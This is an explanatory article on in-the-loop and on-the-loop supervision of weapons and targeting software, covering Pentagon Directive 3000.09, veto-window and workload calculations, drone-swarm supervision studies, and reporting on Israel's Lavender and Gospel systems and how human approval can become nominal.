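# Human-on-the-loop supervision of weapons and how approval becomes nominal

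## What do in-the-loop, on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop mean?

The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that ends in an attack. With a person in the loop, the weapon attacks a target only after that person approves. In human-on-the-loop supervision, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With everyone out of the loop, the weapon attacks and no one can intervene in time.

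The labels describe a person's formal position, not how much the person knows, how long they have to think, or how often they refuse. This matters more now that armed forces use software to recommend targets in large numbers. An officer can approve each recommendation, as the rules require, but check so little that a wrong one would pass, which makes the approval nominal.

### Where the terms come from

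The best-known definitions come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The phrases are older than the report, which quotes an earlier US Air Force prediction that people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor "the execution of certain decisions".

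Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, on 21 November 2012, Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It covers much the same ground in a different vocabulary. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a glossary whose categories line up with the loop terms roughly like this:

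| Arrangement | Human Rights Watch's wording | Nearest category in Directive 3000.09 | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The weapon delivers force "only with a human command" | Semi-autonomous: engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | No shot |
| On the loop | The weapon acts under an operator "who can override the robots' actions" | Operator-supervised autonomous: an operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur" | The weapon fires |
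| Out of the loop | The weapon acts "without any human input or interaction" | Autonomous: can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | The weapon fires, and nobody could have stopped it |

These terms match the Pentagon's categories only loosely. The Pentagon's glossary treats supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out in a review of the original text, so a weapon that an American official calls autonomous may well have an operator who can stop it. *Losing Humanity* uses "fully autonomous" for all out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons with so little supervision that the person might as well be absent. Under the Pentagon directive's definition, a supervisor must also be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, so an operator who can press stop only after the missile has landed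 does not qualify.

The semi-autonomous category is also wider than "in the loop" suggests. It includes fire-and-forget missiles, which home in by themselves after launch, because an operator chose the target beforehand. The operator may also choose a group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the Department of Defense does not accept a model of tank as a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis on a law and national security website, considers a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether approval to attack the group still allows the drones to hunt the tanks one by one.

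A weapon can also move between categories. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security that the operator makes the final call on each target. An operator who does that is in the loop. When Human Rights Watch described South Korea's SGR-1, a stationary sentry gun on the border with North Korea, the gun needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal had already reported that it also had an automatic mode. The Pentagon classifies a weapon with both kinds of mode by the more independent one, so it treats the weapon as autonomous when deciding who must approve it.

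Examples with nobody in or on the loop are rarer and disputed. Just Security counts Israel's Harpy drone, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. It also reports that Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in February 2025, as able to carry out a whole attack without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy on board a drone, though the V2U has come closest. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, notes that there is no agreed international definition to settle such disputes.

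The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued by President Trump on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defense secretary) 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September. The department does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, though it could have finished one without announcing it. The January 2023 wording therefore remains the one to quote.

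### The default: what silence means

Suppose a small attack drone is about a minute from reaching a military base. The base has a gun that can shoot it down. A radar tracks the drone, and software classifies it as hostile.

When the operator is in the loop, the gun cannot fire without her permission. The console shows her the drone's track and a request to fire. She looks at the radar picture, and perhaps a camera feed, and presses a button to approve. If she is on the phone to another post when the request appears, the gun does not fire and the drone hits the base.

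If she is on the loop, the console announces that the gun will fire in, say, ten seconds. Those ten seconds are her veto window, in which she can still stop the engagement. If she is on the phone this time, the gun fires and the base is safe. If she is out of the loop, the gun fires as soon as the software has classified the track, and she learns of it when she hears it fire.

The results change if the drone belongs to the base and is returning with a broken identification signal. In the loop, the phone call does no harm, because the gun cannot fire without her permission. On the loop, the gun shoots down the base's own aircraft because the call distracts her from stopping it. Out of the loop, the gun shoots it down even if she is paying attention, because she cannot intervene.

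The main difference between the first two arrangements is what happens if the operator does nothing: an in-the-loop weapon holds its fire, while an on-the-loop weapon goes ahead and shoots. An inattentive operator may therefore let an attack through in the first case and let the weapon hit a wrong target in the second. Which mistake is worse depends on what is coming and what else is in the sky, which is why on-the-loop weapons are well suited to missile defence. Supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed vessels from "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from the senior review that the Department of Defense requires for other autonomous weapons, provided they select and engage only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.

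Even with this rule, real weapons can be hard to classify. C-RAM is an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. A US Army publication describes an operator who certifies the target, which sounds like approval. Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, describes the same operator as having only a veto. Human Rights Watch quotes both. Which description is right depends on whether the gun fires when the operator does nothing.

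Requiring approval before a weapon fires protects against an operator who fails to answer, but not against one who says yes every time. Much of the trouble with approval starts from this limit.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, including some who work for the Pentagon. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required the military to keep a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he is "simply wrong". The belief persisted in June 2026, when an unnamed Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous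 capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The rule requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides where to switch a weapon on, for how long and against what kind of object has exercised judgment, and on some readings that may be enough even if nobody looks at the individual target.

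The rest of the directive fits this reading. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will break off or ask for further input if it cannot. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. These rules would have no purpose if the policy banned weapons that fire without a person's approval. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 update, told reporters at the time that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site.

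How much judgment is "appropriate" remains open. Just Security found no formal or agreed definition, and reports that the US mission to the United Nations described the vagueness in 2016 as deliberate, since the right level changes with the setting. The common error does have some basis in practice. The same analysis found no reports that the United States has deployed an offensive weapon that is fully autonomous, and took the directive to mean that none is currently authorised. But a permission that the Pentagon has not yet granted is different from a rule that it may never grant one. (The law of war puts duties of its own on the person who approves a strike, whatever the Pentagon's policy may be.)

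### Software that recommends targets

The loop terms developed around weapons, but much of the current argument concerns decision-support software, which finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to accept or reject. A separate weapon, often an ordinary bomb dropped from a crewed aircraft, then strikes the accepted targets.

The targeting cycle is the sequence that runs from looking for a target to inspecting the damage. American doctrine has a short version for targets that turn up at short notice: find the target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon and obtain approval, engage, and assess the result. A machine can perform all these steps when the target is a missile heading for a ship. The US Navy, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, describes its Phalanx gun as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. When the target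 is a building or a person in a city, a team called a targeting cell usually handles the early steps. It finds, checks and nominates targets for a commander, who approves or refuses them. A decision-support system takes over the finding and may take over part of the checking, so the commander's approval then rests on material that the software has selected.

Directive 3000.09 does little to keep approval from becoming nominal. A weapon system that cues potential targets to operators still counts as semi-autonomous if the operators decide which ones to select, and semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapon systems. So software could propose a thousand targets a day to an officer who accepts them all, and the officer would formally still be selecting each one.

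*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, proposes extending the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that picks targets and commands drones. The directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the paper argues that such software can meet that test just as a drone can. The proposal would cover systems that act without an operator, but it would do less about systems that wait for an operator who always agrees. Senator Ruben Gallego came closer to that problem in a June 2026 letter to the Pentagon, in which he asked how the revised directive would guard against friendly fire caused by, among other things, targeting recommendations from decision-support systems (Gallego 2026).

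Automation bias is the reason to worry about an operator who always agrees. People show it when they follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a targeting cell, an officer might approve a strike on a house that the software has wrongly flagged, or overlook the family next door because no warning appeared on the screen. People can also make the opposite error and reject a machine's advice when it is right, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Which of the two prevails, and under what conditions, is a question for experiments.

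Diplomats and campaigners call instead for "meaningful human control". The standard is disputed, but it usually means that people must have enough information, time and authority to decide on the use of force. A Just Security article describes the phrase as no less ambiguous than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels" and criticizes the interchangeable use of the two. Unlike the loop terms, though, it directs attention to the conditions under which a person decides.

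### When approval becomes nominal

A targeting cell is in the loop if no strike can go ahead without its approval. This is formally the strictest arrangement, but when the cell has many recommendations to review, its approval may be a weaker check than the veto of a supervisor on the loop. Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 raised a similar concern, warning that human approval may not be enough to secure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

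A person in the loop, who must approve each attack, can have less time to examine it than a person on the loop, who can only stop it. The average time spent reviewing a recommendation before deciding on it cannot exceed the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of recommendations. In an invented example, two officers work a ten-hour shift, and one officer reviews each target. Together they have 1,200 minutes, which allows thirty minutes for each of 40 recommendations but only thirty seconds for each of 2,400, even if they never pause. A supervisor on a ship who sees one automatic engagement in the whole shift, and has a minute to stop it, has weaker formal power but twice as long to use it. Real veto windows are often far shorter than a minute, but the labels alone don't show which arrangement provides the stronger check.

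A high volume of recommendations also weakens the default that a strike doesn't go ahead without approval. An officer with a long queue may come to approve whatever gives no obvious reason for refusal. Recommendations then go through unless somebody objects, and the cell works like an on-the-loop arrangement with a very short veto window, whatever its rules call it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch was willing to count a barely supervised on-the-loop weapon as out of the loop. By the same reasoning, an in-the-loop weapon whose approvals get little scrutiny could count as on the loop.

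Approval is nominal when a person formally approves a recommendation but does too little checking to catch a wrong one. The direct test is to slip seeded errors, recommendations known to be wrong, into an exercise and record which recommendations the reviewers reject. If they reject a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones, the difference, *c* − *f*, measures what they contribute by telling the two apart.

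The test subtracts *f*, the share of right recommendations an officer rejects, from *c*, the share of wrong ones rejected, because even random rejection catches some errors. An officer who rejects one recommendation in twenty at random will reject 5% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The records will show regular refusals, but the checking will be worthless because *c* − *f* is zero. An officer who rejects 60% of the wrong recommendations and 5% of the right ones scores 0.55 and is plainly telling some of them apart. Approval is nominal when the difference is close to zero. How far above zero it should be is a judgment about how much harm a wrong strike does, and whoever runs the test should make that judgment before seeing the results.

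A seeded error is fair only if the military holds corroboration that would expose it, meaning evidence for or against the target that does not depend on the machine's recommendation. If the military holds that evidence but the reviewers in the cell have no access to it, their approval is nominal however conscientious they are, and whoever designed the procedure is at fault.

The definition deliberately leaves out speed. A commander may approve in seconds because a careful team spent two days on the file, and some writers hold that control should lie in that earlier work. Another officer may spend ten minutes on a summary without opening the evidence behind it. The test also works for a supervisor on the loop, where *c* is the share of wrong engagements the supervisor stops and *f* is the share of right engagements the supervisor stops. If a cell in the loop rejects 10 of 100 seeded errors,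 and a supervisor on the loop stops 40 of 100 equally difficult ones without stopping a larger share of right engagements than the cell rejects, the supervisor's veto is the better check.

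## How much time does a supervisor have for each decision?

The person supervising an automatic air defence system usually has seconds to stop it, depending on the incoming target's speed and distance. An officer in a targeting cell may have minutes, but only if the cell has enough staff for the number of targets the software recommends. A short calculation gives the maximum time in each case, but people rarely get that much useful time.

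### What happens in automatic mode

Most air defence systems follow the same sequence, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 systems. A radar detects an object, and the system calculates its speed and path. The software compares this track with the zones where the system is allowed to fire, which take account of civilian flight paths. Some systems also check for a friendly identification signal. If there are several threats, the software ranks them. Then the launcher fires. The operator works from the same computed tracks and seldom sees the aircraft or missile itself.

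The operator is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop in automatic mode, when the system runs from detection to firing within limits that people set beforehand. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists three American systems that can fire without a person pulling the trigger for each shot: the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile defence. Whether they do depends on the mode. A British minister told Parliament in 2014 that a person had to authorise weapons release even on Phalanx, so operators of the same gun may be in the loop in one navy and on the loop in another.

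The Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence against missiles. According to NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, such weapons are meant to respond faster than a human could. When Phalanx works as part of a ship's wider defences, the ship's command system controls the gun's mode and its doctrine, the preset rules for engaging targets, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The crew therefore makes much of its decision before any threat appears, and the supervisor then watches for cases where the rules would give the wrong result.

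Aegis supervisors can override the automatic matching of weapons to targets, but ARI's 2026 policy brief *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* notes that the system goes from detection to engagement in seconds. Counter-rocket guns such as C-RAM also fire within seconds of a radar detection.

In a laboratory simulation described in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), some volunteers supervised drones that armed and fired by themselves. The volunteers had 30 seconds before each action to cancel it. Engineers call this kind of on-the-loop control "management by exception". Real crews may get less time. Patriot operators in Iraq in 2003 had about 15 seconds to veto, according to *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), and the system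 shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

### Calculating the veto window

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second. The radar detects it at 20 km, and the ship must stop it by the time it is 2 km away. The missile takes 60 seconds to cover the 18 km in between. The system needs 10 seconds to classify it, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it. The supervisor can use what remains:

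veto window = (detection distance − last safe distance) ÷ speed − classification time − interceptor flight time

= (20,000 − 2,000) ÷ 300 − 10 − 15 = 35 seconds

If six missiles arrive together and one operator has to judge each in turn, that leaves about 6 seconds per missile. Faster missiles shrink the window by more than their speed alone would suggest, because the 25 seconds for classification and flight do not shrink with it. Keeping the other numbers the same gives these results:

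| Missile speed | Time to cover 18 km | Veto window | Share per missile if six arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 60 s | 35 s | 5.8 s |
| 450 m/s | 40 s | 15 s | 2.5 s |
| 600 m/s | 30 s | 5 s | 0.8 s |
| 900 m/s | 20 s | None | None |

Doubling the missile's speed to 600 m/s cuts the supervisor's time to decide to a seventh. At three times the original speed, the interceptor would have to launch before the system had finished classifying the missile, so even an instant human decision would come too late. A better radar that detected the 600 m/s missile at 40 km would bring the time back to 38 seconds.

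These numbers are invented, but the figures for Phalanx are roughly similar. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, an early version of the gun in automatic control ranks the first six threats it sees at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at 3,600 metres. A missile at 300 m/s covers the 5,500 metres between those points in about 18 seconds. A supervisor facing six missiles would have 3 seconds for each, even if they understood the situation as soon as the gun ranked the threats.

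It is unclear how many seconds would be enough. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, with exemptions for defences against incoming munitions and waivers for commanders. ARI's brief relies heavily on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers needed about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding kept improving until about seven. Unlike a driver, who can see the road, a radar operator has to infer from symbols whether a track is a missile or a friendly aircraft. The brief acknowledges that less than ten seconds, its own figure for the British aircraft in 2003, was not enough for a trained Patriot operator. Five seconds might give an operator time to veto an attack, but not to judge reliably whether to do so.

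More time also helps little if the operator has no independent information. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a person under extreme time pressure, with no more information than the system has, cannot reliably override its individual decisions. When the radar has misidentified an aircraft and the operator's screen repeats the mistake, extra time helps only if the operator can check another source, such as a radio call or a flight plan.

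### A thousand decisions an hour

For a targeting cell, dividing working time by the number of recommendations gives the limit, but reviewers also have other work to do. Suppose the software produces *R* recommendations an hour and *n* reviewers share them, each spending a share *u* of the working time on review. If one person reviews each recommendation and the cell keeps up, then:

average review time in seconds = 3,600 × *n* × *u* ÷ *R*

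The most useful number for this formula comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, decision-support software that searches satellite images and other sensor data for possible targets and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Army leaders hope it will allow firing units to make "one thousand high-quality decisions" in an hour. This goal includes decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one.

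In a well-known comparison from Emelia Probasco's study, the corps, with about 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff. The corps developed its methods in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that starts with simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets.

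If 20 people made the thousand decisions, which Probasco does not claim, and spent the whole hour on review, they would have 72 seconds for each. If one commander had to approve every decision, the commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. Both figures can apply in the same cell if 20 analysts share the reviews and one commander formally approves every decision. Press reports have said that some Israeli reviews took 20 seconds, a rate of 180 decisions an hour for an officer who never pauses.

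The cell could spend more than the average time on some candidates by dismissing others quickly. Twenty people have 72,000 seconds between them in an hour. If they dismiss 900 of the thousand candidates in 10 seconds each, they have 630 seconds, over ten minutes, for each of the remaining 100. A commander who sees only those 100 has 36 seconds for each. The goal alone therefore does not prove that approval would be nominal, but the quick dismissals and the analysts' work on the remaining candidates would have to be good, because the commander could not redo either.

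A cell with a hundredth of the staff does not necessarily do a hundredth of the checking. Probasco says that without Maven, people have to gather the data, match weapons to targets and seek permission by hand, so much of the saving in staff may come from that work. But Probasco gives no error rates with the comparison, so it cannot show whether 20 people catch as many wrong targets as 2,000 did. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeated the comparison two years later as evidence of speed.

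### Why queues grow before everyone is busy

A cell with enough staff for its average workload can still fall behind. Cummings and Mitchell point out that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two arrive together, one has to wait. If five recommendations reach a reviewer at once, four have to wait, even if the reviewer had nothing to do twenty minutes earlier.

Textbook queueing theory shows how quickly the delays build up. In its simplest model, recommendations arrive at random, a single reviewer takes them in order, and some reviews take much longer than others. The average wait before a review begins is:

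average wait = average review time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is again the share of time the reviewer is busy. If a review takes a minute on average, the wait is 1 minute when the reviewer is busy half the time, 2 minutes 20 seconds at 70%, 9 minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. A team that shares one queue has shorter waits, but they also rise steeply as the team nears full capacity.

The veto window keeps running while a supervisor on the loop deals with something else, so if they don't get to a warning in time, the attack goes ahead without anyone having examined it. With a supervisor in the loop, a delay holds up the strike, and the target may move away.

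Performance also declines before people run out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. The research is on people supervising automated vehicles, so 70% is only a rough guide for a targeting cell. Applying a 70% limit to the army's goal would reduce the 72 seconds to about 50, and the lone commander's 3.6 seconds to 2.5.

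### How many drones can one person supervise?

A related measure, fan-out, is the number of robots one person can handle. Researchers calculate it by dividing the time a robot can safely go without attention by the time it takes to correct it, then adding one. If each drone flies well for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is ten.

The formula leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help. Mary Cummings, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Paul Mitchell added this time to the minute of help. If each drone waits two minutes before anyone attends to it, the fan-out falls from ten to four.

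The experiment that measured the waits had 12 participants, nine of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people had the schedule as a table, three had it as a graphic timeline, three had a timeline with the computer's suggestions for avoiding busy periods, and three had the automatic firing with the 30-second veto.

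Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked on the problem. Including all three kinds of delay lowered the predicted number of drones per operator by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version. The drop was 36% for the people with the veto, whose system was supposed to need the least attention. The people with the computer's suggestions kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones. With three people per version, the ranking of the versions is weak evidence, but delays from not noticing appeared in all of them.

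Cummings, Bruni and colleagues had compared earlier studies in a review the year before. Operators who approved each action and had some help with navigation could handle four or five vehicles. In studies with more automation, they could handle between eight and 12, an increase the review links to replacing approval with a veto. But in the study with the highest number, operators still approved mission decisions for up to 12 Tomahawk missiles, which navigated entirely by themselves. Automating navigation may have mattered as much as removing approvals.

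The review is also limited because all its studies used simulators and most relied on expert opinion to judge whether an operator was coping. A more formal model of combat drones predicted that performance would be best with two to four drones and fall markedly beyond about five. In one experiment the review describes, operators supervising four to eight armed drones became used to accepting the drones' proposals, which were usually correct, and more automation led to more attacks on things that were not targets. This suggests that a person may be able to direct eight drones without being able to check what each one attacks.

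Recent demonstrations involve much larger numbers. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) reports that Chinese state television showed a test by the National University of Defense Technology on 20 January 2026. The Chinese military said that one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200 Drone Swarm Controlled by Single Operator*. CETC, a Chinese state electronics company, claims that one person can control 96 drones. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) reports that CETC's engineers said the drones could finish a mission together "even with zero signal". A smaller American test in Florida, a week before the Chinese broadcast, used live warheads. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (2026) describes an announcement by the software company Auterion that one operator directed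 three drones, which destroyed three separate targets.

The Chinese figures measure something different from the older research, so they do not overturn it. Looking at each of 200 drones for 10 seconds would take an operator 33 minutes, so the soldier must be giving orders to the group and leaving software to control the individual drones. If drones keep attacking after they lose their signal, the person who launched them has no veto and is out of the loop for that part of the mission.

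The demonstrations are also some way ahead of ordinary use. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, says that most current "swarms" are better described as one operator with several platforms, and that forces in Ukraine have not used swarms at any meaningful scale. It treats Ukraine's 2025 Spiderweb attack on Russian bombers, which used machine vision and autopilot software, as a sign of what may come. A separate RUSI commentary urges armed forces to make operator workload a criterion when buying such systems. No workload or error figures for the Chinese and American demonstrations appear to be public.

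### When almost nothing happens

Reducing the number of decisions does not guarantee better supervision either, because attention can decline during a long watch, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes a disagreement about its cause. One view is that people become bored and feel no sense of control because laboratory experiments typically use dull displays, which real workplaces may not have. The other is that automation itself makes the decline more likely, however good the display, because people who used to act now watch instead.

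Drone crews work shifts of up to 12 hours and spend most of that time waiting, according to MIT News. A supervisor with one 35-second veto window in such a shift has to be alert for less than a thousandth of it, but she doesn't know when the window will open. If she looks away for the first 20 seconds, she has 15 left to work out what she is looking at. After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army started a programme to improve the vigilance of Patriot operators. John Hawley, who led it, later wrote about the lessons in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

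Boredom affects people's performance differently. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), participants supervised simulated vehicles for four hours with something to do only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted for almost half the time. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, and the runner-up, who scored only 1% below the winner, did well by returning to the screen at regular intervals. Participants generally reacted faster to events announced by the system as the session went on, so the study does not show that bored operators respond more slowly.

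Checking the screen every few minutes may work when a vehicle can wait for help, but it would fail with a veto window of 35 seconds. Responding to an announcement is also easier than noticing that an automatic defence system has mislabelled a friendly aircraft as a missile, because the system reports that engagement in the same way as a correct one.

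## Did Israeli officers approve machine-generated targets in seconds?

At least one officer says he did, telling a journalist in 2024 that he spent about 20 seconds on each person the software had marked as a militant, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military says its rules require far more. A later newspaper investigation found that some reviews took between three minutes and five hours, and that some attacks went ahead with no corroboration. The military does not appear to have released records showing how common each practice was.

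### What Lavender and the Gospel do

Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems that the Israeli military (IDF) has used in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites. In an official account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes it as a tool that combines data from separate databases and suggests which objects an analyst should investigate for links to an armed group. Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, republished by the NZ Herald, gives the example of soldiers using image recognition to find tiny changes in years of satellite pictures that might mean Hamas had buried a rocket launcher in a field.

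Abraham (2024) first described Lavender, software that scores people, in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Officers told Yuval Abraham that the software learned the traits of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those traits among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Elizabeth Dwoskin's sources said a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their address and phone number.

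Somebody has to set a threshold to turn ratings into a list of targets, and the best-known number in the story, 37,000 marked people, depends on that choice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that this was the peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

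The officers described several steps between marking a person and bombing him. Somebody spent the 20 seconds checking the name. A tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert when the marked person entered his family home. Officers then considered how many civilians the strike might kill and chose a weapon.

### The 20-second check

Abraham's six unnamed sources were intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI targeting. They said Lavender was at first only one aid among others. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without asking why the software had picked a name or looking at the intelligence behind it.

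For supposed junior militants, the sources said, the one remaining check was whether the marked person was a man. The military wings have no women in their ranks, so if the target was a woman, the software had probably made a mistake. B. said that he spent 20 seconds on each target at this stage and did dozens a day, and that it doesn't take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He said he had "zero added value as a human". He also said that permission to bomb still depended on a look at the expected harm to civilians.

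The voice check could catch few errors. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and a man's voice would pass the check. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 names with a 10% error rate, 100 names are wrong. If 90 of those belong to men, a perfect voice check rejects the other ten and no correct names, so *c* − *f* is 0.1. If all 100 belong to men, *c* − *f* is zero. Approval based on this check is nominal, or close to it, however carefully the officer listens.

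The sample also shows that better checking was possible. Analysts who examined several hundred names by hand could tell which were wrong, so the military must have had evidence that exposed at least those mistakes. The officers describe a decision to stop reviewing that evidence for each name.

Some of them defended that decision. One said it was worth an officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and that in war you accept the margin of error. B. trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right that grief makes people poor judges, but a sample can only show that about nine names in ten are correct, not which of the 36,000 or so unchecked names are wrong.

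The 10% figure is uncertain. If the sample had 300 names, chance alone would put the true error rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%. The rating threshold matters more than this sampling error. B. said that the army attacked at a lower rating on days without enough targets, and names with lower ratings are presumably wrong more often than those in the sample. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said that the training data included civil defence workers under the label "Hamas operative", so even a "correct" match might be a civilian. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An error rate of 10% would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked, but it doesn't show how many of them were attacked or killed.

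The testimony has weak points too. Only B. gave the 20-second figure, though Abraham attributes the male-only check to several sources. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* reported that "intelligence officers" had admitted to spending only 20 seconds, presenting one man's account as a general practice. B. also said that he and his colleagues did not go through the targets one by one, which is hard to reconcile with a check on each target unless he meant that nobody weighed the evidence for each name.

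### What the Israeli military says

The IDF rejects the officers' account. In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, it said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The longer official account describes three separate roles. A trained analyst investigates the software's suggestion, including the sources behind it, and decides whether the object or person qualifies as a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that finding. An operational commander then considers legal and humanitarian advice and decides whether to strike. Each strike needs its own assessment of military advantage and civilian harm. The IDF says a suggestion from the Gospel or an entry in Lavender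 can never be the sole basis for a target. It also says the tools reduce mistakes by bringing analysts relevant, up-to-date intelligence faster than they could find it by hand.

Under these rules, B.'s 20 seconds would be either a breach or one small part of a longer review by other people. Abraham's sources describe a third possibility, that the army itself dropped the requirement for junior targets. The military's statements don't show what happened on B.'s shift, because they describe the required procedure but give no review times or override rates.

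The military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist, but this denial is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the colonel who headed the AI centre of an Israeli military intelligence unit described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said that his unit ranked the results and set the threshold. Abraham obtained footage of the lecture. In the quoted remarks, the colonel did not name Lavender, and he also stressed that people make the decisions.

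*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law website Opinio Juris, notes that the Israeli military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets in large numbers. The military does deny that people stopped checking those targets.

### Three minutes to five hours

Dwoskin's investigation, published in December 2024, is the main source for the claim that reviews took longer than seconds. She interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of them anonymous, and obtained documents. She reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock in the early days of the war. Many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, and this vetting could take from three minutes to five hours.

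Even the shortest of these reviews, at three minutes, took nine times as long as B.'s. But the range covers two systems with very different outputs, so a five-hour review may have been of a suspected tunnel and a three-minute review of a man's name. Dwoskin does not say how many reviews fell near either end of the range or who gave her the figures.

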